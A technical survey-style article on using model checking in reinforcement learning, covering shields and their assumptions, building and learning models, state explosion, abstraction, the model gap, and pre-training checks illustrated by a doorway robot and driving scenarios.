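# Model checking in reinforcement learning beyond safety shields: checking environments, specifications and rewards

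## Reinforcement learning, model checking and what a shield takes for granted

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, founded the field in the early 1980s, and engineers have applied it mostly to hardware designs. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers most often combine the two in a safety shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. Model checking can also expose faults in the environment where an agent trains, show that no agent could meet a given requirement, help build and test a reward function, and find faults in the finished agent.

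### Markov decision processes

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a simplified Pac-Man in which the agent earns 100 for collecting the food, loses 1 on any step where it doesn't, and should avoid a ghost.

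The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S with an initial state s₀, a set of available actions A(s) in each state s, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to s′ after action a in s, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected return E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

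A policy is memoryless if its choice depends on the current state alone. Memoryless policies are enough for maximising return in an MDP, but not for every requirement, since some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Fixing a memoryless policy π removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a purely probabilistic system, the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

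A model checker that computes exact answers needs P written out, whereas a learning algorithm needs only samples from the environment. The model checker also needs labels, which are named facts attached to the states where they hold, because requirements refer to states only through labels. In the Pac-Man example, a state carries the label "ghost" when Pac-Man and the ghost occupy the same position, and "food" when Pac-Man picks up the food.

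### Requirements as formulas

A requirement in formal language is a specification, and the usual language is a temporal logic, which describes how a run (one possible sequence of states) unfolds. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science. Its main operators are these:

- G φ, "always": φ holds at every step of the run.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds at some step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.
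- X φ, "next": φ holds at the following step.

On a run whose labels alternate forever between {a} and {a, b}, G a and F b are true and G b is false. On a run that starts with a, continues with a step that has no label and then reaches b, the formula a U b is false, because the empty step interrupts the stretch of a's. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the Pac-Man task becomes G ¬ghost ∧ F food. Goodall and colleagues also specify a robot that must collect at least three items, then press a button once, then stay out of a danger zone for good:

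(¬button U items≥3) ∧ F button ∧ G(button → X G(¬danger ∧ ¬button))

The U clause forbids the robot from pressing the button until it has three items. The F clause requires a press, and the G clause rules out both the danger zone and a second press from the next step on.

G ¬ghost is a safety property because any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. F food is a liveness property because the agent may still find food however long it has gone without any, so no finite part of a run can prove a violation.

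A formula is true or false of a single run, but a model usually has many runs, so a query must specify whether the formula has to hold on some run or on all of them. *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, from the documentation for UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, uses E for "there exists a path" and A for "for all paths", with `<>` for F and `[]` for G. So `E<> collision` holds if some run reaches a collision, and `A[] not collision` holds if no run does. One search answers both queries. If the checker finds a path to a collision, that path is a counterexample to `A[] not collision`, and an engineer can replay it step by step. If the checker explores all reachable states without finding a collision, `A[] not collision` holds.

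### Probabilities over all policies

Statements about "some run" or "all runs" do not depend on how likely each run is. If we toss a fair coin until it shows heads, one possible run is tails forever, so "every run reaches heads" is false, even though the probability of reaching heads is 1.

Storm, an open-source model checker, computes such probabilities for MDPs. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, divide the work into three steps: build the model, check it against a property, and extract diagnostic information such as a policy that attains the computed value. An MDP by itself has no single probability of reaching a goal, because the probability depends on the policy. The checker returns an extreme instead. `Pmax=? [F "goal"]` gives the highest probability that any policy achieves in its induced Markov chain, and `Pmin=?` gives the lowest.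 Values at the ends of the scale are the most informative for someone about to train an agent:

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [F "goal"]` is 0 | No policy can reach the goal, however long it trains |
| `Pmin=? [F "goal"]` is 1 | Every policy reaches the goal with probability 1 |
| `Pmin=? [F "bad"]` is above 0 | No policy avoids the bad state with certainty |
| `Pmax=? [F "bad"]` is 0 | No policy ever reaches the bad state |

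The computation is a dynamic program. For the minimal probability of reaching a bad state, set β₀(s) to 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else. Then, for every state that is not bad, repeat

βₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) βₙ(s′).

After n rounds, βₙ(s) is the minimal probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, and as n grows it approaches the value for an unlimited run. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the maximal probability instead. For a safety formula with memory, such as G(a → X b), the checker first builds a small automaton that reads the labels and stores the part of the past that the formula depends on. It runs the automaton in parallel with the MDP, and the probability of violating the formula equals the probability of reaching the automaton's rejecting state.

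Volk and colleagues use model checking, without any training, to analyse First Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states. The best strategy wins with probability 0.6314, and the expected length of a game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose. To examine a single policy, they fix the best strategy and check its induced Markov chain for the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. This is 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy that aims at the cherries.

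### Exhaustive, probabilistic and statistical checking

Exhaustive model checking, UPPAAL's classical mode, explores every reachable state and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. Probabilistic model checking, which Storm performs, computes probabilities and expected rewards by solving equations over the whole model. Statistical model checking, which UPPAAL also offers, estimates a probability from simulated runs, with a stated statistical error.

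Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025), in *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking*, ran both of UPPAAL's modes on the digital twin (a synchronised virtual copy) of a self-driving truck. The exhaustive search explored 1,448,411 states in about seven and a half minutes of processor time and proved that their model of the twin never deadlocks. Because of state explosion, it ran out of memory while checking whether every simulation a user starts eventually ends.

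The statistical mode avoids this problem, but its answers are weaker. Gunasekaran and Haverkort used 100 simulated runs per probability query, and for several properties the tool returned "at least 0.963783". This is the lower end of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval when all 100 runs succeed (0.025^(1/100)), so 100 runs cannot support a higher bound. A failure that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not have appeared.

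The two modes disagreed on one timing property. The exhaustive check returned "not satisfied", while the statistical check put the probability that the property holds at 0.997945 or more. Gunasekaran and Haverkort attribute the difference to the models, because the exhaustive check used averaged delays and the statistical check used the measured distributions. The two queries also test different things, since a property can fail on some runs and still hold on 99.8 per cent of them.

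*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) defines a statistical model checking procedure as sound if its intervals are no wider than promised and contain the true value with at least the chosen probability, such as 0.95. A sound procedure can therefore still produce an occasional wrong interval. *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) places statistical model checking between testing and formal verification, and notes that simulation is the only option for some systems. Simulating an MDP requires a policy for choosing actions, so a plain statistical estimate applies only to that policy, whereas Pmax and Pmin are the maximum and minimum probabilities over all policies.

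### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment, both during training and afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction, a coarse finite model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. They combine these into a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system inside this region, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions or by overwriting an unsafe choice. Probabilistic shields relax this rule and permit an action if the minimal probability of then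 reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is below a threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a demonstration in which the shield's model assumes that a second drone is trying to hit the delivery drone being trained. The shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

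### What the guarantee depends on

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes the original method as offering strong guarantees "at the cost of quite restrictive assumptions". The most basic assumption is that the model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102. The computation doesn't guard against this, because the game counts any behaviour outside the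 abstraction as a win for the system, which "only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction".

Errors in probabilities can matter as much as errors in limits. When Volk and colleagues let the chance of each die face in First Orchard vary between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of fixing it at 1/6, the best achievable winning probability changed from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. The model gap, the difference between the checked model and the agent's actual environment, therefore limits every result of this kind.

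The specification and the labels it uses must also be correct. In the Pac-Man example, "ghost" holds when Pac-Man and a ghost share a position. If the rules let them swap neighbouring cells in one step, they can pass through each other without ever sharing a position, and G ¬ghost stays true. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a shield can keep the system out of states labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

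The same overview uses a small MDP to show a further weakness of probabilistic shields. The specification allows at most a 0.1 probability of reaching a bad state within four steps, and a policy meets it if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield that checks each action separately allows the risky action every time, because a cautious continuation is always available afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at every step therefore violates the specification despite the shield.

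A shield also presupposes that a safe action exists. Goodall and colleagues assume that some policy stays safe with probability 1 from the initial state. Without a safe action, no shield can be computed, and the practical remedy in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to lower the safety requirement. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) shows how the problem can arise during a run. Its example is a mine pump that must switch on after high water and stay off after methane. The specification is realizable, meaning that some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does, as long as high water and methane never occur together. If they do, neither pump setting meets both requirements, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues therefore repair the specification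 at run time. Their program detects the broken assumption, weakens it to fit what happened, and weakens the requirements only if they are still not realizable.

Even when all of this holds, a shield places no condition on the task reward, and its specification is independent of the learning objective. Alshiekh and colleagues present this separation of safety from performance as an advantage, since each can change without the other. The drawback is that a shield does not correct a badly written reward. Learning algorithms that converge on an MDP also converge behind a fixed shield, towards the permitted policy that is best for the reward as written. If an agent is rewarded for standing still, it will learn to do so within the shield's limits.

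With or without a shield, a model checker can directly examine whether the coded environment behaves as its designers intended, whether any strategy can meet the specification, and whether the reward favours the intended behaviour. No calculation inside the model can establish whether the model matches the world outside it.

### The doorway example

A small environment illustrates these checks. A robot stands at a closed door and has two actions, wait and push. Waiting gives a reward of −1, and the door then opens with probability p. If it opens, the robot passes through in the same step, receives a further reward of 10, and the episode ends. Pushing causes a collision, which gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode.

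| Action at the closed door | What happens | Probability | Reward | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | door opens, robot passes | p | −1 + 10 = 9 | ends |
| wait | door stays closed | 1 − p | −1 | continues |
| push | collision | 1 | −20 | ends |

If the robot has neither passed nor collided within the horizon of 50 steps, the episode stops with no further reward. Each state records the robot's situation and the number of steps taken, which keeps the model Markov. The return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards (γ = 1). The two labels that matter are "passed" and "collision", and the natural requirements are F passed and G ¬collision.

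The designer intends p to be 0.1, but a coding error sets it to 0, as happens when a program computes 1/10 by integer division. Both versions have the same states, actions, labels and rewards.

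## Building the model that is checked

Checking the doorway's design, in which p is 0.1, would miss the coding error that sets p to 0. Finding the error requires a model of the code the agent trains in. Engineers write such models by hand, translate them from files that already describe the environment, or learn them from data.

### Models written by hand

People usually write models in a dedicated language, such as the input language of the model checker PRISM. Volk and colleagues model the game First Orchard both in that language and in Python. The Python version consists of an initial state and a few functions that list the actions available in a state, return the possible next states with their probabilities, and attach labels and rewards. The Stormvogel library applies every available action to the initial state and to each new state it finds, until it finds no more. A small version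 of the game, with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, has 90 states.

The modeller decides what a state contains. Volk and colleagues leave out the number of players, because everyone cooperates, and the contents of the basket, because only the fruit left on the trees matters for winning. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. If the program's test for equal states ignored the raven's position, the library would merge states that differ only in that position and build the wrong model. Volk and colleagues therefore suggest simulating and drawing a model before checking it.

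A handwritten model is also separate from the training code, so the two can disagree. If the modeller copies p = 0.1 from the design but the door never opens in training, the checker will still report that the robot can pass it. Stormvogel can avoid this by exposing a model through an interface compatible with Gym, a common standard for reinforcement learning environments, so that an agent can train in the same model that the checker examines.

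*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write a PRISM program from observations of an unfamiliar environment. A model checker would test the program against a specification, and the language model would revise the program in response to counterexamples. Because a program can satisfy its specification and still describe the wrong environment, the agent would also gather new experience in each round. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

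### Models translated from scenario files

CommonRoad, an open-source toolset for automated driving, includes almost 4,000 scenarios converted from real traffic. Each scenario is a file that describes the roads, the obstacles, the movements of other vehicles, and the start and goal of the controlled vehicle. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that translates these files into UPPAAL models. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) revises the vehicle model and uses the revised version for checks before training.

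The translated models are networks of timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite graph of locations joined by edges, with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Conditions on the clocks determine when the automaton may take an edge and how long it may stay in a location. In a timed game, the agent controls some edges and its environment controls the rest.

Lane boundaries, static obstacles and the goal never change, so the translator writes them as constants, which do not add states to the model. It writes vehicles as automata. Two functions, `collide()` and `offroad()`, supply the safety labels. `collide()` covers each vehicle with circles and compares the distances between their centres with a safety margin. Gu and colleagues translated ten scenarios, and all ten models passed UPPAAL's syntax check, which shows that UPPAAL can read the models but does not test whether they behave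 like the original scenarios.

Real numbers need special treatment. UPPAAL does not allow exhaustive analysis of models with floating-point variables, which would enlarge the state space enormously and make calculations numerically unstable. Gu therefore stores each number as an integer with a fixed scale:

2.12 = 21200 × 10⁻⁴

The exponent −4 is a constant, so the state contains only the integer 21200. The exponent also sets the precision. The encoding represents "continuous" actions as a grid of discrete values, so a turning rate between −0.4 and 0.4 has 9 possible values with exponent −1, 81 with exponent −2 and 8,001 with exponent −4.

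The car's position, speed and heading change continuously between decisions. Gu describes them with differential equations over hybrid clocks, special UPPAAL variables that are not allowed in the conditions on edges or locations. Because hybrid clocks cannot affect which transitions are possible, the exhaustive search can leave them out. If they could, the model would be a general hybrid automaton, which combines discrete steps with continuous change. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given state.

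Collisions depend on positions, however, so the search needs some version of them. A function called `sense()` maintains an integer copy. It converts the stored integers to decimals, advances them through one sensing period in short steps of length u, and converts the results back to integers. Each step performs these updates in order:

- acc ← acc + jerk · u
- head ← head + turn · u
- v ← v + acc · u
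- x ← x + v · cos(head) · u
- y ← y + v · sin(head) · u

Here acc is acceleration, jerk is its rate of change, head is the heading, turn is the turning rate, v is speed, and x and y are coordinates. The model describes the car in two ways. Simulation can use the continuous description, while exhaustive search uses the integer copy. A proof that the car never collides applies to the integer copy, and one of Gu's pre-training queries estimates how likely the two descriptions are to diverge.

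Sensing and deciding have separate periods. An automaton called Timer signals the controller at regular intervals to run `sense()`. When a decision is also due, Timer sends a second signal, and the controller chooses an action from the new data. Timer sends both signals from "urgent" locations, in which no time may pass, so the model treats sensing, deciding and acting as instantaneous. A real controller with a noticeable delay would behave differently from the model.

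If sensing and decisions have separate periods, a designer can make sensing frequent without increasing the number of possible action sequences. With nine actions and a horizon of ten time units, a decision every unit gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, while a decision every five units gives 9² = 81.

### Models learned from data

When nobody knows the transition probabilities, a program can estimate them by counting how often each next state follows an action. Finite data leave some uncertainty, so the result is often an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model while the agent trains. They compare three estimators, only one of which has a statistical guarantee for finite data. If the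 agent has tried an action N times in a state, this estimator puts an interval around each observed frequency that extends on both sides by

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ).

Here δ_T is the allowed probability of error for one transition. The estimator splits a total error probability δ equally among all uncertain transitions, so the intervals are all simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

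Suppose the robot at the doorway waits 1,000 times and the door opens 100 times, and the estimator treats all the waits as samples of the same p. Waiting has two outcomes, so δ = 0.1 gives δ_T = 0.05 and η ≈ 0.043. The interval for p runs from 0.057 to 0.143, so the probability of passing within 50 steps, 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰, lies between 0.947 and 0.9996. After 100 waits and ten openings, η would be 0.136, and the interval would include values of p near zero, so the door might almost never open.

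The estimator also assumes that the transition graph (the set of transitions with probability above zero) is known. This assumption is false for the faulty doorway, where the true value of p is 0. After 1,000 waits without an opening, the interval for p would run from a tiny positive constant to 0.043, and it would still exclude 0 however much more data was collected.

A transition probability of zero changes what the agent can reach. Given unlimited time, a robot that keeps waiting passes the door with probability 1 if p is positive and with probability 0 if p is 0. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) prove that the difficulty of checking depends on whether the intervals include zero. If every possible transition has a positive lower bound, questions about whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 reduce to the same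 questions about an ordinary MDP. If an interval includes both zero and positive values, the checker must treat the uncertainty as an opponent that can delete transitions, which makes the problem a game.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in most earlier methods that learn an MDP for checking. These methods sample the environment, infer an interval MDP, and compute lower and upper bounds on the maximal probability of reaching a goal, repeating with more data until the bounds are close enough. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but here the sample size depends on the data. The paper proves that, for standard intervals and some transition probabilities, an endless series of these intervals is certain to include one that misses the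 true probability.

They replace the intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks at the data. The difference lies in the position of "for every t", where t is the number of samples and P the true probability:

- Ordinary interval: for every t, Pr[P is in the interval at t] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Confidence sequence: Pr[for every t, P is in the interval at t] ≥ 1 − δ.

Their method divides the permitted error among all state-action pairs and keeps one confidence sequence for each. When it stops, it returns a value within ε of the true maximal probability of reaching the goal, with confidence at least γ. The user chooses ε and γ. The method assumes a finite set of states, a known transition graph, fixed transition probabilities, and an environment that can restart from its initial state as often as needed. Knowing a minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities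 can replace knowing the graph. Without either, finite data cannot rule out an unseen transition with a tiny probability.

Kueffner and colleagues consider only one earlier method sound. On a set of standard benchmark models, that method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their own best variant needed 1.3 times as many. The guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the samples. If that was a simulator, the guarantee does not cover how well the simulator matches the world.

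By default, Brorholt and colleagues re-estimate their model every 1,000 episodes, and their interval formula does not divide δ among the updates. With δ = 0.1, the error probabilities of ten estimates add up to 1, so the formula alone gives no useful guarantee for the whole series.

The agent's behaviour also affects what it learns. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Brorholt and colleagues found that shields based on the worst values in the intervals did not always lead to safer policies than shields based on the best values. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. Less explored alternatives kept wide intervals and so looked riskier, and the shield based on the worst values kept the agent on the imperfect route.

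### State explosion

A model with k variables that can each take n values has up to nᵏ states. Two cars, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, need eight variables. At 100 values per variable, this gives up to 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ states, which would take 10 petabytes to store at one byte per state. Recording every variable to one more decimal place raises the number to 10²⁴.

In First Orchard, each of the four trees holds between zero and four pieces of fruit, the raven has six positions, and the die has seven values if "not yet thrown" counts as one. That allows 5⁴ × 6 × 7 = 26,250 combinations, of which 22,469 are reachable. In driving scenarios, Gu and colleagues found that the time needed to compute a safe strategy by exhaustive search grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

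Published model sizes are hard to compare because they refer to different kinds of models and different questions. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), for example, covers requirements that compare several runs or policies, which ordinary temporal formulas cannot express.

| Model | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MDPs with transition probabilities learned during training | 202 to 2,000 states | Brorholt and colleagues |
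| Interval MDPs for a drone | 787 to 2,430 states, 0.52 to 14.9 million transitions | Bahmani and colleagues |
| Interval MDPs for a spacecraft | 3,200 to 7,200 states, 1 to 6 million transitions | Bahmani and colleagues |
| MDP with exact probabilities (First Orchard) | 22,469 states | Volk and colleagues |
| Timed automata for a truck's digital twin | 1,448,411 states | Gunasekaran and Haverkort |
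| MDPs with requirements that compare runs | about 2 million states | *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* |

The entries are sizes that the tools handled, not hard limits. The run with 2 million states took about 35 minutes, of which the calculation took less than one and building the model took the rest. The tool ran out of time while building a model with more than 4 million states. COOL-MC, a tool for checking trained policies, reduces this work by building only the states that the policy can reach.

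*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions methods that handle environments with billions of states. The model used to compute a shield can be much smaller than the environment.

Some reductions shrink the model without changing the result of the check. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically with respect to the labels, and shrinks the First Orchard model by 95 per cent. Much of this reduction comes from symmetry. If only winning matters, the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable, so the 625 ways to fill the trees reduce to 70. A decision diagram, which stores repeated structure once, represents the game's 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes.

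### Abstraction and spurious counterexamples

Larger savings require abstraction, which discards detail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone, for which temperature and the goal's location may be irrelevant to avoiding collisions. Dropping a feature leaves the results exact if the feature affects neither the labels nor how the remaining features change. Temperature does not meet this condition if heat reduces the drone's lift. A model without the goal's location can still be used to check G ¬collision, but not F delivered.

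When a dropped feature matters, the modeller can merge the states that differ only in that feature and keep every transition that any of them had. Every run of the original model then has a counterpart in the reduced model, so a requirement that holds on all runs of the reduced model also holds on all runs of the original. A requirement can still fail on the reduced model but hold on the original, because merging can create runs that the original does not have. A counterexample that exists only in the reduced model is called spurious.

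For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six cells with a pit in cell 6. It starts in cell 1, moves to cell 2, then goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Its program would take it from cell 4 to 5 and then 6, but it never enters cell 4. Merging the cells in pairs gives three abstract states, {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The reduced model has a path from {1,2} through {3,4} to {5,6}, so a model checker would wrongly report that the robot can reach the pit.

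Replaying this path in the original fails because the robot arrives in cell 3, and only cell 4 has a step to cell 5. Splitting {3,4} into separate states removes the false path, and a second check proves that the robot never reaches the pit. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this process. It checks a coarse model, replays any counterexample in the original, and splits merged states when the replay fails. It stops when it finds a real counterexample or proves that the requirement holds.

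The replay compares the reduced model only with the more detailed one. If the detailed model omits a second pit in cell 2, the procedure will still classify the robot as safe.

### The model gap

A proof of G ¬collision covers every run of the model. It also holds for the real environment if every real run has a counterpart in the model with the same labels. The model can have additional runs that never occur in reality without invalidating the proof. A proof that some run reaches the goal holds for the real environment only if the run found in the model is also possible there. A deliberately pessimistic model that provides good evidence that a car will not crash may therefore provide poor evidence that it can reach its destination.

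Probabilities are more sensitive to model errors because small errors accumulate. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, the model assigns at most a fraction η of the probability to the wrong next state at each step. The probability of any event within h steps can then be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − η)ʰ, which is at most hη. With η = 0.001 and 50 steps, the error can reach almost 0.05. That may be acceptable for a success rate of 0.9, but not for a computed collision probability of one in a million, because the true probability could be almost 0.05.

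A conservative model lists the possible outcomes of each action without estimating their probabilities. In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a move north can end in either the cell to the north or the one to the north-east. A proof of safety covers both outcomes, so it holds however often the wind blows. But a very rare gust counts as much as a common one, so the checker may find no safe strategy even where the actual risk is small. The model also excludes gusts that push the drone two cells, unless someone adds them.

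Probability intervals are less pessimistic. They protect against errors in the model's probabilities, such as a slightly loaded die in First Orchard, but not if the true probability lies outside its interval or the model lacks a state or transition.

Conformance testing looks for such omissions by running the same actions in the model and in the environment and comparing the outcomes. CommonUppRoad supports a limited form of this, in that it can export a trajectory from UPPAAL to CommonRoad, whose separate drivability checker tests it for collisions and for leaving the road. A disagreement would reveal an error in the translation. However, both tools start from the same scenario file, so neither can detect an error in that file. The exported trajectories are also only a sample. Even if 3,000 independent tests found no mismatch, the mismatch rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent at 95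 per cent confidence, and this bound would hold only for situations like those tested.

Monitoring continues the comparison while the agent is in use. Delgrange argues that verification should continuously calibrate the learned model against the real environment. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trains mainly in one corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as highly rewarding. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. If a monitor only checks whether observations contradict the model, it might not react until a forklift appears, when a collision may be unavoidable. By also tracking how much data supports each prediction, the monitor could mark the shortcut as uncertified before the robot enters it.

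## Checking the environment before training

Before training, a model checker can determine whether the task can succeed in the environment. For the doorway, this takes one query, `Pmax=? [F "passed"]`, on a model built from the training code. Each state includes the step count, so the result accounts for the 50-step limit.

### One query for the doorway

Let xₙ be the highest probability of passing with n steps left. With no steps left it is 0. With n + 1 steps left, pushing gives 0 and waiting gives p + (1 − p)xₙ. Waiting is never worse, so

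xₙ₊₁ = p + (1 − p)xₙ, and therefore xₙ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the result for 50 steps is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. With the coding error, it is exactly 0, which means no policy can pass the door. The developer therefore knows to look for the fault in the environment rather than the agent.

Training reveals the fault much less clearly. In the intended version, each wait has an expected reward of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so a robot that always waits has an expected return of 0, the best possible. In the faulty version, waiting through the whole episode returns −50 and pushing at once returns −20, so the robot learns to push. A robot that chooses its actions at random starts at about −21, so the learning curve rises by about one point and then goes flat. A developer might blame the learning rate, the amount of exploration or the reward. Raising the collision penalty from 20 to 100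 would even seem to help, because the robot would stop colliding and stand at the door for 50 steps instead.

Faults in deep reinforcement learning programs often cause odd behaviour without an error message, as Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*. Their tool monitors a training run for symptoms and suggests causes. On 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it diagnosed the faults in 83 per cent of cases. Its advice would probably be misleading for the doorway robot. When an agent repeats the same actions from episode to episode, a symptom the tool calls "action stagnation", one possible cause it suggests is that the agent is stuck in a local optimum. But the robot keeps pushing because pushing is the best policy in the environment as coded. The tool's environment check would miss this fault because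 it looks for invalid or infinite numbers, and the doorway produces none.

A developer could also find this fault with a script that always waits. With p = 0.1 the script passes in all but one episode in 200, so two failures in a row would be strong evidence of a bug. But this works only because the right policy is obvious. Pmax covers all policies, including ones nobody has thought of.

Computing a probability also reveals errors that a yes-or-no query misses. If p were 0.001, `E<> passed` would still hold, because some run passes the door, but Pmax would be only 0.049. If the code stopped episodes after 5 steps instead of 50, Pmax would be 0.41. Volk and colleagues compute the best winning probability in First Orchard for every limit from 0 to 40 rounds, and similar queries would show how long a training episode needs to be. The developer still needs to know roughly what the answer should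 be, and the solver has to be precise enough. When Volk and colleagues loosened the solver's precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, it returned 0.58 for First Orchard instead of 0.63. A result of exactly 0 is safer because a search of the transition graph can establish it without numerical approximation.

The same query helps after training, when an agent does worse than expected. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports a trained policy that reaches the goal in Freeway, a road-crossing game, with probability 0.7. Model checking the environment without fixing the policy took 0.06 seconds and gave a maximum probability of 1.0. Some policy can therefore reach the goal with certainty, so the shortfall comes from the trained policy.

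### Four queries for a driving scenario

Gu proposes a more extensive check for automated driving and describes this step as one that most studies neglect. It consists of four UPPAAL queries on a model translated from a traffic scenario:

| Query | UPPAAL form | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qa | `Pr[<=MAXT]{fabs(cv-i2d(iv))>THD}` | How likely the controller's value is to drift too far from the true one |
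| Qb | `E[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Whether a safe path exists |
| Qc | `E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()` | Whether a safe path to the goal exists |
| Qd | `strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Whether a strategy exists that stays safe whatever other vehicles do |

Qa compares the model's two descriptions of the car. The variable `cv` is a quantity from the continuous description, such as the distance to the car in front, and `iv` is the integer copy that the controller uses. `i2d` converts the integer back to a decimal, and `THD` is the largest error the designer will accept. UPPAAL simulates the model up to the time limit `MAXT` and estimates the probability that the error exceeds `THD`.

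The two values can differ because the integer copy has few digits and changes only once per sensing period. If two cars approach each other at a combined 20 metres per second and the controller reads its sensors every half second, the distance between the cars can change by 10 metres from one reading to the next. That is more than two car lengths, so the cars could collide between readings without either reading showing it.

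UPPAAL checks Qb and Qc by exhaustive search. For Qb, it looks for a run on which the car never collides or leaves the road. For Qc, it looks for a state in which the car is at the goal and is safe. Gu interprets this as a safe path to the goal, although the formula requires safety only on arrival. If either search fails, no policy can do what the query describes in this model, so training would be a waste of time.

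Both queries use the operator E, which requires only one suitable run, so the search can pick whichever choices by other vehicles suit the car. Qd instead requires the car to stay safe whatever the other vehicles do, and the resulting strategy is also the safety shield for training.

If Qd succeeds, Qb must also hold, because following the safe strategy produces a safe path. So if Qb fails, Qd must fail too, and the designer can skip its more demanding computation. Neither query tests whether the car can reach its goal. In the faulty doorway, Qb and Qd both hold because a robot that waits forever never collides, and only Qc fails. All four queries can also succeed when the car has no reliable way to reach the goal. Qc may find a route that depends on another driver giving way, while the strategy from Qd may keep the car safe by never entering the intersection. A designer who needs a guarantee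 of arrival has to add a query for a strategy that reaches the goal safely whatever the other vehicles do.

Gu links each pattern of results to changes in the model:

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Qa is too high | The controller works with inaccurate data | Store more digits or sense more often |
| Qa is acceptable, but Qb or Qc fails | The available actions and timing allow no suitable path | Decide more often, change or add actions, or extend the time limit |
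| Qa, Qb and Qc are satisfactory, but Qd fails | Other vehicles can force the car off its safe path | Change how the car can behave, or decide more often |
| All four are satisfactory | None found | Train, with the strategy from Qd as a shield |

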